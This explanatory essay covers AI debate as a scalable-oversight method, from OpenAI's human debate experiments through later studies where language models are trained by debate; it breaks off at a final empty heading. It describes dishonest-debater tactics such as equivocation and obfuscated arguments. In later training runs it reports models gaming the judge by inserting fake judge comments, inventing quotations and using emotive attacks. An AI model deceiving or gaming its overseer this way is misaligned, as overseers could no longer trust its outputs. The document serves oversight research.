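# The end of OpenAI's human debate experiments and their influence on scalable oversight research

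## What OpenAI's experiments found, why they stopped and where the researchers went

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for producing the kinds of outputs that people rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Debate is one proposal for supervising models when raters can no longer do so. Two debaters, typically copies of one model, defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge's verdict determines the reward.

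Geoffrey Irving, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), the slides of a talk from April 2019, describes a game of 20 to 100 sentences. The debaters take turns, and a person then decides who said the most true and useful thing. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one.

The hope behind the game is that a person can judge the answer to a hard question even though the full argument for it may be far too large to read. The argument can be drawn as a tree, with the answer at the top and a few smaller claims below it that together imply it. Each claim is split in the same way, down to facts that anyone can check. Researchers call this splitting decomposition. If the answer is wrong, there is a mistake somewhere in the tree, and the opposing debater should know where because it is a copy of the first. That debater picks the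 branch with the mistake, then the branch below it, until one small claim remains for the judge to rule on, so the judge reads only a single path. If a capable opponent with every reason to find a mistake fails to show the judge one, the judge has some grounds for trusting the branches left unread.

### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

Researchers can test without any AI whether real people judge well enough for debate to work, by having human experts play the debaters. Irving hired Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes to run these tests, as he recalled in episode 16 of the alignment podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022). The other main researchers in the second half of 2019 were Irving, Long Ouyang and Paul Christiano. Christiano had already devised iterated amplification, a closely related method in which a person answers a large question by handing parts of it to copies of a model.

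*Writeup*, the report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on those six months, compares the problem to a layperson hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look. This gives the physicist good reason to get lazy. Rules that rewarded the physicist for honesty might also work for a machine, and a failure to find such rules would be a bad sign for supervising machines with more than human expertise.

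One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by whatever means worked. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that demand careful thought and little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level in a container when an ice cube with a big air pocket melts in it. The team wanted puzzles that clever judges often got wrong and that the debaters understood thoroughly. A question about slinkies didn't meet the second requirement because, although videos showed plainly what a slinky does, nobody on the project could find a compelling explanation of why.

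At first the debaters exchanged free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers from the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk were to read the transcripts and vote. Barnes and her colleagues planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing and judges who had seen a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. (The second comparison resembles what later researchers call consultancy, in which one expert argues alone to the judge and is assigned the wrong answer half the time.) But the workers hurried, so the researchers brought in better judges, who could question the debaters. The debates still went wrong, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

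So the team put the statistics aside and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, a target that a working method should clear easily. The researchers then ran debates repeatedly. If the debates held up, they looked for harder questions and more devious tactics, and if the dishonest debater won, they identified the tactic, wrote a rule against it and started again. This was quick but produced little measurement. In an earlier interview, from April 2021, Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing.

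Recruiting judges remained difficult. Workers from another service, Positly, also turned out to be inattentive or poor at critical reasoning. In *Debate update*, the team's last report, published in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano describe the screening test they adopted. To select judges who reasoned well but were bad at physics, it admitted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

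The first dishonest tactic was evasion. When asked an awkward question, the dishonest debater would pretend not to understand it, ask something in return, and go back to the most compelling part of their own case. Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters gave an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then attached objections to the other's argument. The next round covered only one disputed objection, and the judge decided the debate based on the last round, which was the narrowest.

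That repair exposed a worse problem, because 250 characters leave a lot of room for ambiguity. One puzzle concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. But "the iceberg" could mean two things. If it means the ice alone, the displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow, because the air has stopped pushing water aside. If it means the ice and air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater claimed to mean the ice alone when the honest debater challenged the increase, and the ice and air together when the honest debater challenged the overflow. The judge looked closely at only the challenged half of the argument, which was always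 defensible under the meaning the dishonest debater had chosen.

Barnes wanted debaters to commit themselves in advance. She first thought of having them write down every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge, and this became cross-examination. The rules call for saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy whether the statement referred to ice and air or only to ice. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it can't know which answer will be convenient. If it answers "only ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater points out that the air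 escapes rather than sinking lower. If the copy gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge.

Because nobody can save a copy of a person, Barnes and her colleagues devised substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could take the debate back to the point where the disputed term first appeared and choose again. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could have kept going back indefinitely. Barnes and Christiano described another, in which each debater has a teammate who reads the debate only as far as the original statement and then has to answer questions about it.

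Some repairs changed the scoring. A dishonest debater could keep a debate going in circles by returning to the same question whenever they got to choose the branch. Under the new rule, a debater lost a small part of their score each time they chose. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was would regain those points on reaching it, whereas a dishonest debater searching a sound argument for a mistake would keep losing points.

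### Arguments that nobody can fault

One tactic kept working through every change of rules. In August 2026, Irving told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, that Barnes had found and fixed other flaws in quick succession, but that the team then found this tactic and got "stuck on that one".

Irving had partly anticipated this. In his slides of April 2019, a debater called Alice claims there are no black swans, because otherwise her clever opponent Bob could find one. Bob can neither find one nor rule them out. As Irving noted, how strongly Bob's failure counts as evidence depends on how good he is at finding swans, and in general no argument Bob could offer the judge will establish that.

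Later that year Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet goes farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not identify the flaw.

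By December 2020, she and Christiano had a general method for constructing such cases, which they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few errors that neither debater can locate. Their clearest example comes from formal logic.

A dishonest debater who has to defend a false claim F can pick a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is 50% likely to be true. They then assert both "A" and "A implies F", which together yield F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, "A implies F" is false, because F is false. If A is false, "A implies F" is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. The honest debater knows that one of the two is false but can only guess which, with a 50% chance of being right.

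The dishonest debater then supports each half in turn. To support A, they pick a new 50% statement B and assert "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". When A is true, both new claims are true. When A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The debater can split "A implies F" and every later claim the same way, always turning a true claim into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. The number of claims doubles each round, but only one is false, so after ten rounds there is one false claim among 1,024. An honest debater who guesses at each fork will reach it once in 1,024 debates on average, and a judge who checks 20 of the claims at random will find it about 2% of the time.

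The version for ordinary language is looser. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest expert would say, that is probably true if their answer is right, and that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for it and repeat. After enough repetitions, they either are defending something true or have collected so many false premises that almost any conclusion follows. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could do this for all the physics questions they had been studying.

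A judge cannot simply refuse to believe arguments of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. When Barnes and Christiano began to write out honest arguments for two physics problems, each tree ran to about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded, and an error in any one of many claims could invalidate the conclusion. A dishonest debater can complain that such a tree surely contains a mistake, without being able to say where, and an honest debater can make the same complaint about an obfuscated argument. If the judge samples the steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument and almost all correct in the obfuscated one.

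An expert may still sense that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because reasoning from energy is usually simpler than reasoning from forces, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The judge always lacks that feel for the subject, which comes from solving many problems, and the honest debater often cannot turn it into steps that a layperson can verify.

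All this reduced what debate could promise in theory. In the formal model, where the judge can do only a modest amount of computation, debate was supposed to secure correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially long. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, debate can be trusted only for a much smaller class, MA, which is roughly the questions whose answers have a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a checker with access to random numbers to verify. Debate might still handle arguments too large for an unaided person, but they would have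 to be small compared with the computation spent on training. Barnes and Christiano also remarked that anyone able to check that many steps could skip the debate, have both sides write out their whole proofs, and run a model trained to imitate a human checker over them.

The logic is sound, but the evidence for the claim about human debates is much weaker. Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano had made up some obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed them" and come away pessimistic, and that they had not established the result in a way that other people should necessarily believe. She hoped somebody would test it properly. But she thought that failing to reproduce the effect with people would prove little, because people are not used to arguing this way and debaters could become very good at it with training.

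### Why the experiments with people ended

Given this diagnosis, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to verify by debate. Supervising a system that makes such decisions would require either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot the flaws, or a way to trust what a model has learned from its training data without arguing out each case. They had been thinking about the second option, and their stated reason for turning elsewhere was that it was "better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research than through human experiments". That seems right, because debates between people don't show how a neural network generalises.

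They had in mind an idea that Barnes calls imitative generalisation, which she explained to Filan with an example. If every husky in a set of training photographs stands in snow, a network may learn that snow means husky. The proposal is to search instead for a written guide to dog breeds that people find plausible in advance and that leads them to the right labels on the training photographs. "Look for snow" would fail the first requirement. People would then use the guide to label new photographs, and a model would learn from those labels. Barnes acknowledged that nobody had a practical version.

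She also told Filan that she mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems by debate, and that she thought Christiano didn't either. They studied it as a stand-in for iterated amplification, which has the same basic limitations but is much harder to test with people, because a tree of 30 questions needs 30 participants and a debate needs only three. The details of the rules hardly mattered for that purpose. They adjusted the rules to learn which problems a rule could fix, and by the end of 2020 they had found one that it could not. She said Irving thought it more likely that developers would use something like debate.

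### Where the three researchers went

Irving, Christiano and Barnes all eventually left OpenAI, but the dates do not suggest that their departures ended the work. Irving wrote in a forum comment that he moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019. The project's last report came out at least a year after he left and credits him with comments on drafts. Christiano left in January 2021, the month after that report. Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when she said she no longer worked on debate and was doing "miscellaneous stuff". She later founded the group that became METR, which tests what AI models are capable of.

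Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then went into government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he worked on evaluating advanced models at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is a senior technical adviser. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. In his government post he recuses himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could lower it significantly.

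Irving was the one who kept pursuing debate. In 2022 he told Filan that he was still building up to it at DeepMind, now with language models. The original design had the judge stay silent until the end, but Irving had come to think that judges need to ask questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood. One of his projects at DeepMind, GopherCite, taught a model to support its answers with quotations from sources, partly to increase the number of checkable facts on which a debate could end.

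Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in April 2024, according to his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that progress on safety was too slow for the speed of AI development and that too few senior researchers worked close to policy. At first he spent most of his time there on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2026 he moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and co-founded Sequent, a research organisation since renamed Resolution. He is its chief scientist, and he told Reed that its initial list of research areas includes scalable oversight and complexity theory.

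## Later experiments with human judges

In 2022 a group at New York University (NYU) began testing debate with human judges again, using short stories instead of physics puzzles. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Stories are convenient for testing debate because reading one is enough to make a debater more expert on it than a judge who hasn't read it.

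Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer to a question about a story or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have at most 500 characters, plus one to three short quotations, and writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw the arguments as well. Judges did best with the quotations alone, and adding the arguments did not help. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

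The two arguments had not responded to each other, which might have been the problem. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals, kept only the better-performing half of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. The judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading the arguments and rebuttals, which was not a significant difference. When the scoring rewarded them for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave 4.9 right answers for each wrong one, with or without the arguments.

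### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In NYU's next study, the judge could not read the story at all. The study is an example of what Julian Michael calls sandwiching in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Researchers cannot easily measure whether a method helps people perform above expert level, so they measure whether it helps non-experts reach that level.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's competitive debate team and six were on the research team. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They left out questions that could be settled by a sentence or two of the story.

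The judge starts by giving a probability to each of two answers. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's, then the judge and the debaters take turns until the judge stops the debate. Debaters have 750 characters a turn, up to 250 of which can be quotation. The software highlights verified quotations in yellow, so the judge knows that those words are in the story. On each turn the judge can ask questions, demand an answer to a particular point and revise the probabilities, which both debaters see.

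The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Because the score is logarithmic, judges maximize their expected score by reporting their real confidence. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, and a judge who goes to 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. The penalty is included because debaters in an endless debate would eventually quote the whole story. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer.

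For comparison, the researchers devised consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, gets twice as much space per turn as a debater. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending but not whether it is correct, so a consultant who refused to answer questions would reveal that the answer was wrong. Michael and colleagues regard consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, in which nobody contradicts a model that has learned to sound right.

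Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and contained 68% as much text. Judges scored −0.89 on average in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where they would have done better to stay at 50% confidence and stop immediately.

The ten-point gap in accuracy is not very secure. It is based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies and is barely significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). The team also didn't think of consultancy until June 2023, four months after it started collecting debates, so the two had different mixes of participants. When a forum reader called the main result close to nothing, one of the researchers replied that this was the comparison they had cared about from the start, and that each debate took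 about two hours of people's time.

The judges' mistakes are more informative, although there were only about 25 in each format. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues call this "obfuscating" the evidence, but it differs from the obfuscated arguments that stopped OpenAI's team. Here the consultant knows where the evidence is and hides it, and an opponent who has read the story can produce it.

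In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 33% the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could respond. Practice should reduce mistakes like these. The two best judges, both of whom co-wrote the paper, got all 36 of their debates right.

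The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 as the expert. Debate had no advantage in these tests, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer in a consultancy (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Dishonest human consultants, by comparison, fooled their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues see a trend in which more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. That would matter a great deal because models keep improving, but GPT-4's overall results in debate and consultancy don't differ significantly from the human ones.

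### Language models as the debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided better evidence for the trend. The researchers kept the hidden stories and verified quotations but used language models as the debaters, which let them vary the debaters' skill. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model, which had not seen the story, choose the most convincing one.

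Human judges were right 88% of the time when the strongest debaters argued, compared with 78% in consultancy and 60% with no help. A model judge that had not read the story was right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. The researchers also ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength. The more persuasive a debater was in the tournament, the more accurate a GPT-4 Turbo judge became when two copies of that debater argued against each other. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

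*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers some support for the finding about consultants. In one experiment, language models gained less from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges need to ask questions, as Irving had come to believe. Their 21 human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read a finished transcript. Michael and colleagues had suggested three possible reasons why their own result was better than that of the 2022 experiments. Their judges could not skim the story, their debaters had to keep defending their claims, and their judges could ask questions. Since Khan and colleagues got a clear benefit from three fixed rounds without questions, hiding the story seems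 to have mattered most. Judges who could skim it were already right about 75% of the time, so the arguments could improve their accuracy less, which helps explain why the 2022 experiments failed.

But hiding a story from the judges is also an unusually easy test of debate. Critics of the paper pointed out that its judges differ from the debaters only in what they have read. The judges can follow the reasoning once they see the relevant page, but a person judging a machine that reasons better than they do may not be able to. One critic proposed using physics questions with a noticeably weaker model as the judge, and counted only results better than the judge's unaided attempt as an improvement.

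One of the researchers agreed that debate needed testing in other settings, and said the team had first tried tasks in which the judge and debaters had the same information. Those attempts failed because models weaker than GPT-4 judged too poorly, and when GPT-4 played every role, the debate mostly added noise. The researcher considered a few weeks of failed attempts only weak evidence against debate, and said it would be stronger evidence if a new generation of models failed to help a GPT-4 judge on questions that they could answer but GPT-4 could not.

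The choice of stories also favoured debate because a model assigned to argue for the wrong answer could nearly always find some quotation in a long story to support it. On general-knowledge and algebra questions, a model in that position would often concede. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot.

In 2024 NYU researchers tried to test debate with judges who lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves, rather than access to a text. They asked non-programmers which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, and gave them a search engine and either two debating models or one consultant. The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project.

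On easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for a wrong output. The team moved to harder questions and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the prompt hinted at deception. They removed the hints and gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the code's execution, but the model still made obvious mistakes, and on these harder questions so did the honest side. Judges did so well in consultancy that the researchers concluded the test was invalid. This was reasonable, because if a single dishonest expert cannot mislead the judge, an opposing debater has nothing to correct. The pilots are therefore not evidence for or against debate.

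When debates are about stories, judges also don't have to overcome their own opinions. In the 2023 study, judges began within five points of even odds in 91% of debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had already made up their minds. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether surgical masks block airborne germs better than homemade cloth ones. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite scientific sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

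Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not significant (*p* = 0.2). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The difference comes from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by five. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. The study is therefore better evidence that an opponent protects people from being talked out of correct answers than that debate corrects entrenched beliefs.

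### What an experiment on debate should measure

All these studies compare judges' average accuracy with a baseline. OpenAI's team instead looked for any tactic that would beat the rules, and its December 2020 report gives no accuracy rates. An average only describes how judges fared against the debaters who took part. But training would push a model towards whatever wins, so a dishonest tactic that no student debater thought of could still make the method fail. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their high accuracy may be partly due to dishonest debaters missing a strong strategy or giving up too easily.

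Barnes and Irving discussed the later experiments in 2025, in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) that proposed new debate rules. Irving wrote that experiments since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained and deeply engaged judges, and a demanding standard: "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability". She argued that aiming only to beat a baseline by a significant margin requires many examples, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that he had recently been telling a colleague, Jacob Pfau, that high standards set her experiments apart from some of the later ones.

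The figures partly support Barnes. OpenAI's team had aimed for more than 90% accuracy, and none of the later averages for human judges reaches that. The comparison is a little unfair to the experiments that used stories, because Michael and colleagues estimated that ambiguous or faulty questions limit accuracy there to about 92.5%. Letting judges decline to rule when unsure could also raise accuracy. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges reading finished debates were right 94% of the time on the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident. That only works if confident judges are reliably right, and in the 2023 debates judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

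High standards also leave some questions open. OpenAI's researchers played many of the roles themselves, and a few people looking for failures may find one that better debaters would avoid. In the same exchange, Barnes said it was plausible that her honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have built steadier arguments from several independent lines of evidence. The search for winning tricks did not show this, and an average over many debates would not have shown it either.

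The later papers differ in how much they credit OpenAI. Both papers by Parrish and colleagues cite the original 2018 proposal but not the experiments with people. Michael and colleagues build on that proposal, change several of its rules, discuss the physics debates at some length and thank Irving, Christiano and Barnes for comments on a draft. Khan and colleagues cite Barnes's 2020 report among earlier tests of debate, but take their consultancy baseline from NYU. Khan also thanks Barnes for "many formative discussions over the years". Samuel Bowman, a co-author of all four papers, said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that his group's programme owed "a big debt" to earlier work by Irving, Christiano, Barnes and others.

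Michael and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. This is reassuring for debates about stories but is little evidence about other subjects, because an honest debater who doubts a step can check it against a story that takes half an hour to read. The average debate quoted 3.5% of the text. Honest debaters did miss evidence, but they could have found it in the story. Questions about a character's motives leave slightly more room for obfuscation, since no single sentence may settle them, but the arguments are still short.

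The researchers suggested watching for the problem on harder questions. If it appeared, they wrote, a judge could rule only for a side that had proved its case. The judge would then no longer count an opponent's failure to find a flaw as evidence, which would defeat much of the purpose of debate.

Irving said in the 2025 exchange that he hoped for more experiments with people and new sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Pfau suggested asking whether a given textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof, so checking its steps would not expose the lie. The honest debater would have to persuade the judge that a textbook would be unlikely to use that proof, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

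## Training language models through debate

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models using a judge's verdicts, but none of the experiments with human judges trained a debater this way. Since 2023 several groups have done this training with another model as the judge.

### How the training works

Google DeepMind published a simple version of debate training in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. The method has two roles, a proposer and a critic. The proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic argues that it is wrong. A weaker model, the judge, reads both and rules on whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the proposer's reward is the share of rulings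 in its favour. If six of the eight favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

One model plays both proposer and critic, and training makes its high-scoring solutions and critiques more likely. The judge stays the same throughout. The proposer chooses its own answer, whereas the studies that used stories assigned debaters wrong answers to defend.

After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic exists only to make the reward accurate. They accept that it may lie, as long as the proposer's answers end up correct. Only the proposer needs to be honest in this setup, whereas OpenAI's team had asked whether the honest debater wins.

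Brown-Cohen and Kenton replaced the human judge because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), more than people can read for every reward. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. People would write the rules of the debate and revise them after auditing the results. Human judgment would then affect the training only indirectly, and much would depend on how well the judge model resists manipulation.

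### From written critiques to self-play

OpenAI kept the human judge in its next step. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. William Saunders had built the web interface for the physics debates, as Barnes and Christiano acknowledge, and co-author Long Ouyang had also been on the debate team. People found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. The critiques also helped them find the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

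The setup Saunders and colleagues used is roughly half a debate, since the critic gives one critique and nobody replies. The critic was trained to imitate critiques written by people, so it was not rewarded for misleading anyone. But Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could detect flaws they did not describe, and no clear sign that larger models closed this gap. Barnes had been in a similar position with the argument about water jets.

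In 2023 Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train debaters on questions about stories the judge could not read. The two debaters never saw each other's arguments, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. The judge trained alongside them on the correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. More persuasive debaters did not clearly make a given judge more accurate, so the improvement probably came from training the judge.

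In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did not train any models, but used them in place of human judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. However, when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. That was discouraging for training, because debate improves the reward only if it improves the judge's answers.

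*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), from New York University, showed the first clear gain from training debaters. A small model debated copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on verdicts from earlier experiments with people. As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while trained consultants tended to repeat themselves.

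Rebuttals made little difference, though. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, also worked as well as debates with two. The judge benefited from seeing evidence for both sides, but debate is supposed to help on harder questions because debaters expose each other's mistakes, and there was little evidence that they did.

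### Critics that fool the judge

The 2026 experiments no longer hid stories from the judge, which saw the whole problem and solution. Its only disadvantage was being less capable.

In DeepMind's main experiment, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge evaluated the solution without a critic. In the other, the reward depended on whether the model's answer matched the known answer, which showed how much the model could learn from perfect feedback. The debate runs used the known answers only to measure performance.

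Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, also called judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge. The proposer had learned to add fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions, and it did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the proposer did not learn this trick, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

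Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the known answers. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the worst and best methods, or about 45% of the gap. The gain is small and rests on only three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty, because attempts at the same problem are not independent. They put more weight on the stability, which is reasonable because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

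This result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although the critic could still reason privately at any length. The drawback of these limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, critics will hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

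Even within the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and called flaws catastrophic and irrefutable. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did early in training but rarely by the end, because doing so lowered its reward. The reward also overrode the researchers' instruction that the proposer give wrong answers. The proposer obeyed at first and then learned to solve the problems anyway.

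To see how much depended on the judge, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the proposer rebut the critic restored the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, so the extra turn seems to have helped despite how both sides had learned to argue.

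In July 2026, researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, described a smaller experiment on competition mathematics in which judge hacking was worse. With a much weaker model as judge, debate training produced more accurate proposers than training without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

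Answers could improve even as the verdicts got worse because the training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. The proposer could keep learning as long as the judge rejected correct solutions somewhat less often than wrong ones. The evidence for this improvement is thin, since it comes from a single run of each version. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems before the researchers restricted the length of its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to solve them with shorter reasoning.

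The MATS researchers suggested penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an attack is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether these changes would make the rules robust or whether subtler tricks would keep appearing, as they had for OpenAI's team.

### What the critic adds and what the judge must be able to do

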